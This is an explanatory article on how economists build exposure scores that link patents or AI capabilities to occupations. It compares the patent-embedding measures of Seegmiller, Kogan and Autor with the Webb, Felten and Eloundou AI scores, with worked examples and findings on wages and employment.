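# Bryan Seegmiller's patent-based measures of job exposure compared with other AI exposure scores

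## What an exposure score is and how one is built

An exposure score is a number that economists assign to an occupation to measure how closely a technology relates to the work people in that occupation do. A high score for insurance clerks means that the technology is closely related to their daily work, such as reviewing claims and checking forms. The score alone does not show whether the clerks gain or lose. Most scores start from tasks, which are descriptions of single activities within an occupation, such as "review insurance claims".

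Bryan Seegmiller, an economist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, and several coauthors build their scores by matching the text of patents to descriptions of jobs. Michael Webb also starts from patents. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans start from the human abilities that jobs require. Tyna Eloundou and her coauthors had people and the language model GPT-4 rate tasks one at a time.

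The measures that Seegmiller built with Leonid Kogan and with David Autor cover all patented technology, from machine tools to payment software, whereas economists use the scores of Webb, Felten and Eloundou to measure exposure to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Acemoglu, Autor, Hazell and Restrepo used Webb's and Felten's scores and a third index to find the tasks that AI could do, and noted that the indices are based on different assumptions about AI's capabilities.

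### Why economists build exposure scores

Nearly all of this work is based on a simple model of production, which *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) describes in its review of the field. A job is a bundle of tasks, and a firm gives each task to a worker or a machine, whichever costs less. A new technology therefore changes the cost of particular tasks first. Employment and pay change later, after firms have bought the technology and reorganized around it.

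Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, give an example of the lag. In the 1990s inventors patented a wave of technologies close to the routine work of order-fulfillment clerks, and the clerks' hourly wages then fell by about 20 percent relative to other clerical occupations. This is one illustrative case, and changes in the mix of workers can also shift average wages. But it shows why an economist would want a measure that moves before the wage data do.

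The other reason is that nobody keeps good records of adoption. Kogan and colleagues have no direct data on when firms started using the inventions they study. A firm may use its own invention before receiving the patent, and other firms may adopt it years later. Data on AI adoption are at least as scarce. When Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) presented their score in *Occupational, Industry, and Geographic Exposure to Artificial Intelligence*, they attributed the lack of systematic evidence partly to the newness of the field and partly to a lack of tools to measure AI's impact. Five years later, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* still found no detailed measurements of how workers use AI or how firms introduce it. The column describes exposure scores as both a useful proxy and "conjecture".

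### The measures in order of appearance

In 2018, Felten, Raj and Seamans published a first method for linking advances in AI to occupational abilities. Webb followed with patent-based scores in 2020. In 2021, Felten and colleagues introduced the AI Occupational Exposure (AIOE) score in the *Strategic Management Journal*.

Seegmiller's line of work became public in December 2021 with *Technology-Skill Complementarity and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2021), which compared patents with occupations over the years 1850 to 2010. In a later version, under a new title, Kogan and colleagues wrote that their measure seemed to combine labor-saving inventions, which replace workers in a task, with technologies that call for skills the current workers lack. Their 2023 paper, revised in November 2025, separates labor-saving technology from labor-augmenting technology, which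 makes workers more productive in a task. Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller similarly distinguished automation from augmentation in *New Frontiers*, a 2022 working paper that the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in 2024.

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues published their score in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), a few months after ChatGPT came out, and a *GPTs are GPTs* article followed in *Science* in 2024. Two papers from 2025 build on Seegmiller's approach. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) applies it specifically to AI and machine learning, while *Technology and Labor Markets* (Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) applies it across almost two centuries.

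### Four choices behind every score

To build an exposure score, researchers must decide how to describe the technology, how to describe the job, how to link the two descriptions, and how to add up the results for a whole occupation. The table shows the first three decisions for each measure.

| Measure | Technology | Job | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kogan et al. | Text of major patents in any field | Task descriptions in the DOT | Text similarity |
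| Autor et al. (augmentation) | Patents in any field | Job titles from census write-ins | Text similarity |
| Webb | Titles of AI patents | Task descriptions in O*NET | Shared verb–noun pairs |
| Felten et al. | AI applications, such as image recognition | Abilities in O*NET | Judgment of crowd workers |
| Eloundou et al. | A rubric about time saved by language models | Tasks and activities in O*NET | Judgment of people and GPT-4 |

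Patents have dates, so a score based on them can change from year to year. They also describe inventions that already exist. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues consider this, along with freedom from the biases of expert opinion, the main advantage of using patents. A rubric can also cover technology that doesn't exist yet. Eloundou and colleagues ask whether a language model, or software that could be built on one, would at least halve the time a task takes at the same quality. They admit that the 50 percent threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

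To describe jobs, American researchers have two government catalogs. O*NET, the Department of Labor's current database, replaced the older Dictionary of Occupational Titles (DOT) and lists the tasks, skills and abilities of each occupation. The version that Eloundou and colleagues used has 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks, plus 2,087 broader "detailed work activities" that several occupations can share. The level of detail matters because one activity can cover quite different work. For example, "execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier who cashes checks at a window and an online merchant who e-mails a receipt, but a language model is much more useful to the merchant.

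Either catalog describes a job as it was when the catalog was written. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, this is a basic limit of all exposure scores, because an important technology often changes the work process itself. A task may disappear because the new process no longer needs it, even though no machine has taken it over, and its old score is then a poor guide to the worker's prospects.

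Linking by judgment and linking by text have different weaknesses. A human rater can consider what a tool would do for a worker, but has to know the work. The raters Eloundou and colleagues recruited knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations. GPT-4's ratings changed with the wording of the prompt. Yin, Vu and Persico, in a working paper cited by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, found that scores of this kind vary substantially with the choice of model. Text similarity costs less and is repeatable, but it measures only shared subject matter.

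The way task scores are combined can change how occupations rank. O*NET marks some tasks as core and others as supplemental, and Eloundou and colleagues give core tasks double weight. In a job with two core tasks and one supplemental task, the weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If a language model could speed up only the supplemental task, the job would score 0.2, compared with 0.33 under equal weights. Double weighting still produces some odd results, such as a fairly high score for barbers, which Eloundou and colleagues attribute to ignoring how much each task matters to the job.

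An average also hides how exposure is spread across a job's tasks. A job with ten half-exposed tasks has the same mean as a job with five fully exposed tasks and five unexposed ones. Hampole and colleagues therefore measure the concentration of exposure as well as its mean, since a worker with some unexposed tasks can shift effort to them.

### How text becomes a number

The simplest way to compare two texts is to count the words they share, but this works poorly when the texts use different vocabularies, as patents and job descriptions do. Seegmiller, Papanikolaou and Schmidt (2022), in *Measuring Document Similarity With Weighted Averages of Word Embeddings*, illustrate the problem with one document that contains "dog" and "cat" and another that contains "puppy" and "kitten". The two documents mean nearly the same thing but have no words in common.

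Their remedy is the embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a word or text. They use a ready-made set called GloVe, which gives each word 300 numbers. Its makers counted how often each word appears within ten words of every other word in a huge body of text, with nearer neighbors counting for more. They then had a computer search for vectors that satisfy, as nearly as possible,

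$$x_i \cdot \tilde{x}_k + b_i + b_k = \log X_{ik},$$

where $X_{ik}$ is the count for words $i$ and $k$, $x_i$ and $\tilde{x}_k$ are their vectors, and the $b$ terms adjust for how common each word is. Words that keep similar company end up with similar vectors.

To get from words to a document, Seegmiller and colleagues take a weighted average of its word vectors. The weights are known as TF-IDF, for "term frequency–inverse document frequency":

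$$w = \frac{\text{uses of the word in the document}}{\text{all words in the document}} \times \log\frac{\text{number of documents}}{\text{documents containing the word}}.$$

A word that turns up in almost every document gets a weight near zero. Kogan and his coauthors compute the second factor separately for patents and for job descriptions, so that "invention", which appears in most patents, hardly counts when it comes from a patent. The last step is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction:

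$$\cos(A,B)=\frac{A\cdot B}{\|A\|\,\|B\|}.$$

It equals 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles.

In an invented example, each word's embedding has two numbers. A billing clerk's job description consists of the word "invoice", with embedding (1, 0). One patent contains "payment" (0.8, 0.6) and "system" (0, 1), and another contains "lathe" (0.28, 0.96) and "system". There are 1,000 patents in total. "Payment" and "lathe" each occur in 10 of them, and "system" occurs in 500. With logarithms to base 10, "payment" and "lathe" each get a weight of ½ × 2 = 1, and "system" gets ½ × 0.30 = 0.15. The payment patent's vector is then (0.8, 0.6) + 0.15 × (0, 1) = (0.8, 0.75), and its cosine with the clerk's job is 0.8 ÷ 1.097, or 0.73.

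| Similarity to the clerk's job | Payment patent | Lathe patent |
|---|---|---|
| Counting shared words | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings, equal weights | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| Embeddings, TF-IDF weights | 0.73 | 0.24 |

Embeddings can separate the two patents, which word counting cannot do, and the weights widen the gap by making "system" count for less. The lathe patent still gets a positive score, though. The same happens with real data, where nearly every pair of documents comes out somewhat similar, so Seegmiller and his coauthors set all but the highest similarities to zero.

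Seegmiller and colleagues acknowledge that there is no true measure of similarity between a patent and a job to check their method against. They give examples, such as an 1883 knitting machine patent whose closest match is operators of textile knitting and weaving machines. They also tested the method on occupations alone, reasoning that workers should move more easily between jobs with similar tasks. Similarity between job descriptions did predict how often workers switched occupations, somewhat better than weighted word counts did. This is decent evidence that the embeddings capture the content of jobs, but only indirect evidence that they work for patents, because the test didn't include any.

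### Why exposure has no sign

A close match between a patent and a job shows that the two concern the same work, but not how the invention affects the worker. Kogan and colleagues discuss a patent for a "process for amplifying nucleic acid sequences", the technique now called PCR. The patent text is similar to the routine tasks of clinical laboratory technicians and the non-routine tasks of biochemists, so their method treats the invention as labor-saving for the technicians and labor-augmenting for the biochemists. An invention can also have both effects on the same job. For example, a patent for automated loan processing resembles both the routine and the non-routine tasks of loan officers.

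In the economic model of Kogan and his coauthors, when a machine for a task gets cheaper, firms replace workers with machines, but the task's output also gets cheaper and customers want more of it. Pay for the task falls if the first effect is stronger (if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor exceeds the elasticity of demand for the task) and rises if the second is. A similarity score includes neither elasticity, so it can't show whether pay will rise or fall. To predict the direction, Kogan and his coauthors assume that machines replace labor more easily in routine tasks, and they treat this as a hypothesis to test against employment data.

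Other authors define exposure without specifying whether the technology helps workers or displaces them. Eloundou and colleagues, for example, define it as a proxy for potential economic impact. Readers tend to assume one effect or the other anyway. In their review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues list the Eloundou score among measures of AI's potential to replace labor. They also report that Fossen and Sorgner read the AIOE as a measure of how far AI complements workers, although Felten and his coauthors took no position on that. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues conclude that exposure scores have no commonly accepted interpretation.

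### From correlation to cause

If occupations with high scores later lose jobs, the technology may be responsible. But firms may also have been short of a certain kind of worker and paid for inventions to do without them, in which case labor market conditions led to the patents. To distinguish between these explanations, economists look for an instrument, a source of variation in exposure that is plausibly unrelated to other causes of changes in employment. They use only the part of exposure that the instrument predicts.

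Hampole and colleagues build their instrument from historical hiring networks between firms and universities. Kogan and colleagues use the fact that inventions in one field lead to inventions in another. They predict the number of major patents in each technology class from breakthroughs in other classes five to twenty years earlier, then combine that prediction with how closely each industry's past patents in the class resembled an occupation's tasks. A current shortage of clerks cannot have caused a breakthrough in another field a decade ago, but the estimate still assumes that those old breakthroughs are unrelated to anything else now affecting clerks in those industries.

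## How Seegmiller and his coauthors match patents to jobs

In the November 2025 version of *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan and colleagues give each combination of occupation, industry and year two exposure scores. One measures how closely new inventions relate to the job's routine tasks, which they interpret as exposure to labor-saving technology. The other measures how closely new inventions relate to its non-routine tasks, which they interpret as exposure to labor-augmenting technology. Order clerks can therefore have different scores in different industries and years.

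### Building the two scores

Kogan and his coauthors first sort tasks by whether they are routine. They treat each of the about 90,000 sentences in the 1991 DOT's job descriptions as one task and use GPT-4 to label it routine, non-routine or mixed. The prompt defines a routine task as one that workers do by following explicit rules, so that a programmer could in principle spell out every step for a machine. GPT-4 labeled 62 percent of the tasks routine, 15 percent non-routine and 22 percent mixed, and the researchers grouped the mixed tasks with the non-routine ones. The label is meant to describe the task itself, regardless of what machines can do at the time, so booking an airline ticket was routine long before computers could do it.

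Next they keep only breakthrough patents, because most patents change little. A breakthrough patent ranks in the top 10 percent for being unlike earlier patents and like later ones. The method comes from Kelly, Papanikolaou, Seru and Taddy (2021), who compare each patent's text with the text of earlier and later patents. If few inventors had written about an idea before and many wrote about it afterward, it was probably important. Kogan and his coauthors look five years ahead, so nobody can yet use their method to identify the breakthroughs of 2025.

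They then compare each breakthrough with the routine and non-routine parts of every job description, using the embeddings and cosine similarity described above. Patents have become longer and more technical over time, so the researchers remove each year's average similarity. Next, they rescale the results so that pairs at or below the 80th percentile score 0 and the closest pair scores 1. In slides for the paper, Kogan and colleagues give the example of Jeff Bezos's patent for one-click buying. Its closest match among routine tasks is the work of order clerks, who process orders that customers send by mail or telephone. For computer programmers, a patent for installing licensed software is closer to the routine tasks, while one for training a neural network is closer to the non-routine tasks.

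In the slides, the researchers also report a check on 10,000 randomly chosen patents. They asked GPT-4 whether each invention could perform some of the tasks that workers used to do. The answer was yes for 86 percent of pairs between a patent and the five occupations with the most similar routine tasks, but for only 4 percent of pairs with the five least similar. For non-routine tasks, they asked whether the invention could make workers more productive, and the answer was yes for 83 and 10 percent of pairs. This is a fairly easy test, since it leaves out the pairs near the 80th percentile, where mistakes are more likely.

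The last step is to add up the similarities:

$$\xi^{j}_{o,k,t}=\theta^{j}_{o}\,\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{b\in B_{k,t}}\tilde{\rho}^{\,j}_{o,b}\Bigr), \qquad j\in\{R,N\}.$$

Here $\xi$ is the exposure of occupation $o$ in industry $k$ and year $t$, and $j$ stands for routine ($R$) or non-routine ($N$). $B_{k,t}$ is the set of breakthrough patents issued to firms in that industry that year, $\tilde{\rho}$ is the adjusted similarity between a patent and the occupation's tasks of type $j$, and $\theta$ is the share of the occupation's tasks of that type.

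Suppose that 60 percent of a clerk's tasks are routine, and that firms in the clerk's industry receive two breakthrough patents in a year. Their similarities to the routine tasks are 0.3 and 0.5. One of them also has a similarity of 0.1 to the non-routine tasks, and the other has none. With natural logarithms,

$$\xi^{R}=0.6\times\log(1.8)\approx 0.35, \qquad \xi^{N}=0.4\times\log(1.1)\approx 0.04.$$

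The clerk is far more exposed to labor-saving than to labor-augmenting technology. Two more patents like these would raise the labor-saving score to 0.57, less than double, because the logarithm shrinks large totals. Kogan and his coauthors use the logarithm because patents are spread very unevenly. Just under half of all occupation–industry pairs have no breakthrough patents in a given year.

Older research often used the routine share alone, which measures how much of a job machines might someday take over. The new score also depends on whether anyone has invented those machines. Labor-saving exposure is highest in the middle of the wage distribution, while labor-augmenting exposure rises with pay.

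### Why one score became two

The early drafts compared patents with all of an occupation's tasks at once and gave each job a single score. In the August 2022 version, Kogan and colleagues found that when this score rose by one standard deviation, the average worker's earnings fell by about 2 percent over the next five years. The highest-paid workers in each job lost more than 4 percent. Automation could explain the losses of low-paid workers, but it less obviously explained those of the highest-paid.

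These losses fit their suspicion that the score mixed labor-saving inventions with technologies that require new skills. The two can be hard to tell apart, as an early-twentieth-century patent for making glass sheets shows. The process replaced skilled glass blowers with machinery that also needed skilled operators. Many plants that made glass by hand closed, and the blowers' wages fell by 40 percent.

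The drafts used a single score, which predicted lower employment and lower wages in exposed occupations. The two scores that replaced it predict opposite changes in employment, and only the labor-augmenting score predicts especially large losses for the best-paid workers.

### Employment and pay in exposed jobs

Kogan and colleagues used census data from 1980 to about 2010 to measure how whole occupations changed over periods of roughly a decade. They controlled for anything that affected an occupation across all industries, or an industry across all occupations, in a given period, so the general decline of clerical work can't explain the results. They tested whether clerks, for example, did worse relative to other workers in the same industry when that industry patented more clerk-related technology.

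The table compares a job at the 90th percentile of exposure with one at the median. The wage bill is everything employers pay workers in the job.

| Change over ten years | Labor-saving | Labor-saving, with instrument | Labor-augmenting | Labor-augmenting, with instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage bill | −4.6% | −4.3% | +9.1% | +6.7% |
| Employment | −3.9% | −2.7%* | +8.3% | +7.1% |
| Average earnings | −0.7% | −1.7% | +0.8%* | −0.4%* |

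\* Not statistically different from zero at the 5 percent level.

The instrument described in the previous section has this form:

$$Z^{j}_{o,k,t}=\theta^{j}_{o}\sum_{c}\alpha^{j}_{o,k,c}\,\hat{N}_{c,t}.$$

Here $\hat{N}_{c,t}$ is the predicted number of breakthroughs in technology class $c$, and $\alpha$ is the similarity between the industry's patents in that class and the occupation's tasks five to ten years earlier. The instrumented estimates for the wage bill are close to the original ones, which supports a causal interpretation. The evidence that labor-saving technology reduces the number of jobs is weaker, because the instrumented estimate for employment is too imprecise to rule out an effect of zero.

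Kogan and his coauthors also checked whether firms were inventing technology to replace workers who had become expensive. If so, fast wage growth should predict more labor-saving patents a few years later. They found little sign of this.

### What happened to the people in those jobs

Average earnings are a poor guide to what happens to individuals. If the lowest-paid clerks lose their jobs, the average for the remaining clerks rises even if nobody gets a raise. Kogan and his coauthors therefore linked survey data on occupations to Social Security earnings records, which let them follow people's earnings for years afterward, even when people changed employer or occupation. Their sample covers workers aged 25 to 55 from 1981 to 2016, with about 2.8 million person-years.

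An increase in labor-saving exposure from the median to the 90th percentile lowered a worker's earnings over the next five years by 1.7 to 2.3 percent, according to the paper's table of estimates, though its text gives 2.2 to 2.9 percent. For comparison, average five-year earnings growth fell by 5.2 percentage points in the Great Recession. The losses were similar for workers with and without college degrees and at every level of pay within a job. The authors see no clear pattern by age, but in their instrumented estimates workers aged 45 to 55 lost more (3.2 percent) than those aged 25 to 35 (2.1 percent), and the difference is statistically significant.

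A small average loss can mean everyone loses a little or a few people lose a lot. The records don't show who was laid off, so Kogan and his coauthors count a job as lost if the worker left the employer within five years and had earnings growth in the bottom fifth. High labor-saving exposure raised the chance of such a job loss by 1.1 percentage points, from a base of about 17 percent. Workers who lost their jobs by this definition saw their earnings fall by 94 log points on average, or about 61 percent. Multiplying 0.011 by 94 gives about 1 log point, roughly half of the average loss.

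Labor-augmenting technology had a more surprising effect. Although employers hired more people in the exposed jobs, workers who were already there earned about 1.3 percent less over five years. The instrumented estimate is nearly the same size but isn't statistically different from zero. The average also hides large differences between workers:

| Workers already in the job | Effect of labor-augmenting exposure on five-year earnings |
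|---|---|
| Aged 25 to 35 | 0.0%* |
| Aged 45 to 55 | −1.8% |
| Lowest-paid quarter of the job | −0.9%* |
| Highest-paid 5 percent of the job | −4.6% |

\* Not statistically different from zero at the 5 percent level.

For the highest-paid workers, the instrumented estimate is also −4.6 percent and clearly different from zero. Their chance of losing their job rose by 3.8 percentage points, which accounts for about three-quarters of their lost earnings.

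Kogan and his coauthors attribute this to skills being tied to a particular generation of technology. Someone who has spent twenty years mastering one system has the most to lose when employers switch to another, even if the new system makes the occupation more productive, while new hires can arrive with the right skills. In line with this, new entrants to exposed jobs earned 2.4 to 4.1 percent more relative to similar incumbents. This evidence is weaker because it uses only about 57,500 observations and people choose which industries to enter. The differences among incumbents are more convincing because they don't depend on who moves.

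These are also only the direct effects. When an industry's combined exposure rose by one standard deviation, its productivity grew by about 6 percent more over five years, and its workers earned about 2.5 percent more after adjusting for each worker's own exposure. Workers in an innovative industry can therefore gain from inventions that affect other workers' tasks. To estimate this gain, Kogan and his coauthors had to compare industries within the same broad sector, which makes it harder to rule out other causes.

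### Using job titles to find augmentation

In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) separate helpful from harmful technology without asking whether tasks are routine. They match patents to two descriptions of each occupation. A patent counts as automation if it resembles the DOT's descriptions of what workers do, and as augmentation if it resembles job titles, which give an idea of what the occupation produces. The titles come from an index of about 30,000 that Census Bureau staff use to classify the jobs people write on their forms.

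A 1976 patent for an automatic mail processing apparatus matches the tasks of mail handlers and counts as automation. A 1999 patent for repairing fingernails matches the title "Technician, fingernail" and counts as augmentation. Some matches are less direct, such as a patent for a wash-and-wear coat that counts as automation for laundry and dry-cleaning workers.

Autor and his coauthors use all patents from 1920 to 2018, while Kogan and his coauthors use only breakthrough patents. In each decade, they keep the 15 percent of matches with the highest similarity. They then add up each occupation's matches, giving more weight to patents cited more often than others of the same age, and take the logarithm of the total. As in Kogan and his coauthors' method, one patent can count toward both automation and augmentation.

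Autor and colleagues first used the scores to study where new kinds of work come from. The Census Bureau adds titles to its index when coders keep seeing a job that doesn't fit existing titles, as with "Artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "Sommelier" in 2010. They estimate that about 60 percent of workers in 2018 had job titles that were new since 1940. An occupation with 10 percent more augmentation exposure gained about 2 percent more new titles over a decade. Automation exposure made no clear difference after they accounted for augmentation.

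This method risks circularity because the same index supplies both the titles used to define augmentation and the new titles that augmentation is supposed to predict. A new title such as "Solar photovoltaic electrician" could link solar patents to its occupation just by being in the index. Autor and his coauthors repeated the analysis after removing each decade's new titles before matching the patents, and got similar results.

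The two exposures also had opposite effects on employment between 1940 and 2018. The table shows the effect of a 10 percent increase in each.

| Change in employment per decade | Without instrument | With instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | +0.14% | +0.36% |
| Automation | −0.10% | −0.42% |

Their instrument relies on the long delay between a breakthrough and the inventions that follow from it. They record whether an occupation's exposure to breakthrough patents two decades earlier was above the median, and control for its exposure to all patents at that time. The instrumented estimates are several times larger than the ordinary ones, perhaps because errors in the exposure scores pull the ordinary estimates toward zero. They are also less precise, so their signs are more reliable than their sizes.

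The results suggest that the balance has worsened for workers. After 1980, new job titles responded only about half as strongly to augmentation as before, and automation seems to have reduced employment more. But Autor and his coauthors warn that their scores measure quantity too roughly to establish whether this change is real.

### Weak points and the authors' replies

Patents don't record adoption, so the timing of exposure is uncertain. Kogan and colleagues assign each patent to the year it was issued, which for the median breakthrough was three years after the application. They accept that this blurs the timing and rely on the instrument, individual earnings histories and comparisons between industries to rule out slow trends with other causes. The earnings losses are also slightly larger over ten years than over five, so the findings don't seem to depend on the exact year. This is a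 reasonable defense of the average effects, but it doesn't show when a new system would reach a particular clerk.

A patent may also be matched to the wrong industry, because the firm that patents a technology may sell it to firms in another. Kogan and his coauthors tried reassigning patents to the industries that buy from the inventor's industry. The loss from labor-saving technology stayed at 2.1 percent. The loss from labor-augmenting technology shrank from 1.3 to 1.1 percent and was no longer statistically significant, although it remained large for the highest-paid workers.

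Much innovation is never patented. A firm can keep a new production method or an in-house program secret, and Autor and colleagues acknowledge that patents overrepresent inventions that are hard to hide. They argue that no other source describes American innovation in as much detail over so many decades. That is a good reason to use patents, but the bias remains. If firms tend to patent the machines in their factories and keep their office software secret, the scores will understate the exposure of office workers.

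Automation and augmentation exposure are also hard to separate. In the data of Autor and his coauthors, the two had a correlation of 0.74 across occupations from 1980 to 2018. They attribute this partly to the many inventions that do both and to growing demand for an occupation's output, which encourages both, but they concede that it may also reflect the limits of their method. The estimates therefore depend on occupations where the two scores diverge, such as machinists, who had more automation, and industrial engineers, who had more augmentation. If the automation score were only a noisy version of the augmentation score, though, it should not predict falling employment while the augmentation score predicts growth. Kogan and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.8 between the two scores at the industry level, where they stopped trying to separate the effects on productivity and combined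 the scores.

Finally, Kogan and his coauthors use GPT-4 to decide which tasks are routine. Because GPT-4 learned from recent text, it might call a task routine because computers now do it. The label would then partly reflect the outcome it is supposed to predict. They acknowledge this possibility, but show that the share of routine tasks in each occupation has a correlation of 0.81 with an older index of routine work by Daron Acemoglu and David Autor. However, that index uses O*NET data from 2010, near the end of the period they study, so it could contain some of the same hindsight.

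They also sorted tasks by how much experience they require. High labor-saving exposure then reduced the wage bill by 5.7 percent and high labor-augmenting exposure raised it by 7.6 percent, but GPT-4 supplied those labels too. *New Frontiers* provides better support because Autor and colleagues found the same pattern in employment without using a language model to label tasks. The two projects still share patents, word embeddings and a coauthor, so some errors could affect both.

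## How Webb, Felten and Eloundou score jobs, and where the scores disagree

The data behind the Kogan and Autor scores end in the 2010s, before language models came into wide use. The scores of Webb, Felten and Eloundou measure exposure to AI specifically, and each gives an occupation a single number that doesn't change from year to year.

### Webb's verb–object pairs

Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, compares patents with job tasks by looking for actions that appear in both. He selects machine-learning patents and uses a computer to extract each verb and its object from their titles. This gave him 8,000 verb-object pairs from 16,400 patents, according to Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*. He extracts pairs from about 18,000 O\*NET task descriptions in the same way, then checks how common each task's pairs are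 among the patent pairs.

Suppose a patent is titled "Method for detecting defects" and an inspector's task is to "detect flaws in finished parts". The verb-noun pairs are "detect, defect" and "detect, flaw". Webb groups nouns by meaning, so these two can count as a match. If 40 of the 8,000 patent pairs matched the inspector's pair, it would score 0.5 percent. An occupation's score is an average over its tasks, weighted toward the frequent, important and relevant ones. Steele and Cruz (2026) report an average score of 0.42 and a maximum of 1.49 in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*.

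The method is easy to inspect because anyone can look up which verb-noun pairs gave a job its score. But the pairs leave out context, so "detect defects" looks the same whether the defects are in steel or in software.

To test the method, Webb first applied it to industrial robots and software, which had been in use long enough for their effects to appear. Employment and wages later fell in occupations highly exposed to them. He then used the size of those declines to predict the effects of AI. By his measure, high-paid jobs are the most exposed to AI.

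The test is good evidence that the matching works for two earlier technologies. It is weaker evidence for the forecast, which assumes that AI will affect exposed jobs as robots and software did. There is reason to doubt that assumption, because the labor-augmenting score of Kogan and his coauthors predicted growing employment.

### Felten's abilities

Felten and colleagues start from 52 abilities in O\*NET, such as oral comprehension and static strength, rather than from tasks. They take ten AI applications from a list kept by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The ten include image recognition, translation, language modeling, speech recognition and abstract strategy games such as chess. About 2,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, judged whether each application was related to each ability.

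The answers give a relatedness score $x_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 for application $i$ and ability $j$. An ability's exposure is the sum over the ten applications, and an occupation's AIOE is a weighted average over its abilities:

$$A_j=\sum_{i=1}^{10}x_{ij}, \qquad \text{AIOE}_k=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{52}A_j\,L_{jk}\,I_{jk}}{\sum_{j=1}^{52}L_{jk}\,I_{jk}}.$$

Here $L_{jk}$ is the level of ability $j$ required in occupation $k$, and $I_{jk}$ is the ability's importance there. Each is divided by the maximum of its O\*NET scale. For chief executives, oral comprehension has a level of 4.88 out of 7 and an importance of 4.5 out of 5, so its weight is 0.70 × 0.90, or 0.63. Static strength has a level of 0, so its weight is 0.

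For example, a job might use only two abilities. Oral comprehension has an exposure of 6 and a weight of 0.63, and manual dexterity has an exposure of 2 and a weight of 0.21. The job's score is (6 × 0.63 + 2 × 0.21) ÷ 0.84 = 5. Felten and colleagues then standardize the scores so that the average occupation scores 0.

Dividing by the weights lowers the relative scores of jobs that draw on many abilities. Before this step, surgeons and physicists have almost the same total exposure, 3.28 and 3.14 standard deviations above the mean. The division lowers the surgeons' score relative to the physicists' because surgeons also need steady hands and sharp senses, while physicists rely on a smaller set of mostly cognitive abilities.

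Felten and colleagues weight all ten applications equally, including playing video games. They tried other sets of applications and got similar results, because nearly every application is most strongly related to cognitive abilities. In 2023 they also published a version of the score for language modeling alone.

### Eloundou's time savings

In judging whether a model could halve a task's time, Eloundou and colleagues count quality as equal if the person who receives the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. Each task gets one of three labels, and they add up the labels in three ways:

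| Label | Meaning | Weight in α | Weight in β | Weight in ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | No halving of time, or lower quality | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E1 | A language model alone could halve the time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E2 | Additional software built on the model could halve it | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Suppose a job has ten equally weighted tasks, of which three are E1 and four are E2. Its score is 0.3 under α, which counts only the E1 tasks, 0.5 under β, which also counts each E2 task as half, and 0.7 under ζ, which counts both kinds fully. Most researchers who refer to "the GPT exposure score" mean β.

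Across the whole American economy, the human ratings imply that 3 percent of workers have more than half of their tasks exposed under α, but 49 percent do under ζ. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, argue that no data can settle how much weight E2 should get, because the answer depends on whether one wants to count software that nobody has built yet.

Eloundou and her coauthors labeled the activities that clearly require physical work. Annotators who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI labeled most of the rest, usually without knowing which occupation an activity belonged to. GPT-4 rated every task and was given the occupation along with it.

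People and GPT-4 agreed on 81 percent of tasks under α, but they would have agreed on about 75 percent by chance, because each put only about 15 percent of tasks in E1. The correlation between their α ratings was only 0.22, compared with 0.59 for β. They tended to disagree about meetings and negotiations, where many people would have to change their habits, and about counseling, which by custom requires a human. Much of this disagreement canceled out when Eloundou and colleagues averaged the task ratings by occupation.

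### The five measures side by side

| Measure | Technology source | Job text | Link | Period | Change over time | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kogan et al. | Breakthrough patents in all fields | Routine and non-routine tasks in the DOT | Embeddings | 1980–2016 | Yearly, by industry | Labor-saving and labor-augmenting scores |
| Autor et al. | All patents | DOT tasks and census job titles | Embeddings | 1940–2018 | By decade | Automation and augmentation scores |
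| Webb | Titles of AI patents | O\*NET tasks | Verb–object pairs | Patents before 2020 | Fixed | Assumed to be automation |
| AIOE | Ten AI applications | 52 O\*NET abilities | Crowd ratings | Applications advancing since 2010 | Fixed | None |
| GPT score | Language models and software built on them | O\*NET tasks and activities | Ratings by people and GPT-4 | Early 2023 | Fixed | None |

The Webb, Felten and Eloundou scores are fixed for each occupation, so a researcher can only test whether more exposed occupations fared differently after some date, such as the release of ChatGPT. Kogan and his coauthors can also compare the same occupation in different industries and years.

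### Which jobs come out on top

The AIOE and the GPT score rank jobs similarly, even though the AIOE starts from abilities and the GPT score from tasks. Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, found a correlation of 0.86 between them across 773 occupations. Webb's score is almost uncorrelated with either, at 0.03 and −0.03.

Steele and Cruz list the most exposed occupations under each score. Wastewater treatment operators and civil engineering technicians lead Webb's list, and genetic counselors and financial examiners lead the AIOE. Telephone operators and telemarketers come first in a version of the GPT score that measures how fully a model could automate each task. That version correlates at 0.94 with β at the task level.

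Steele and Cruz offer a plausible explanation for Webb's list. They suggest that inventors are more likely to patent robots and scientific instruments than software that adds a few features to a language model, which would raise the scores of physical and engineering jobs and lower those of office jobs. The patents Webb used also predate ChatGPT, so his score may measure exposure to an earlier kind of AI fairly well but not how chatbots affect jobs such as telemarketing.

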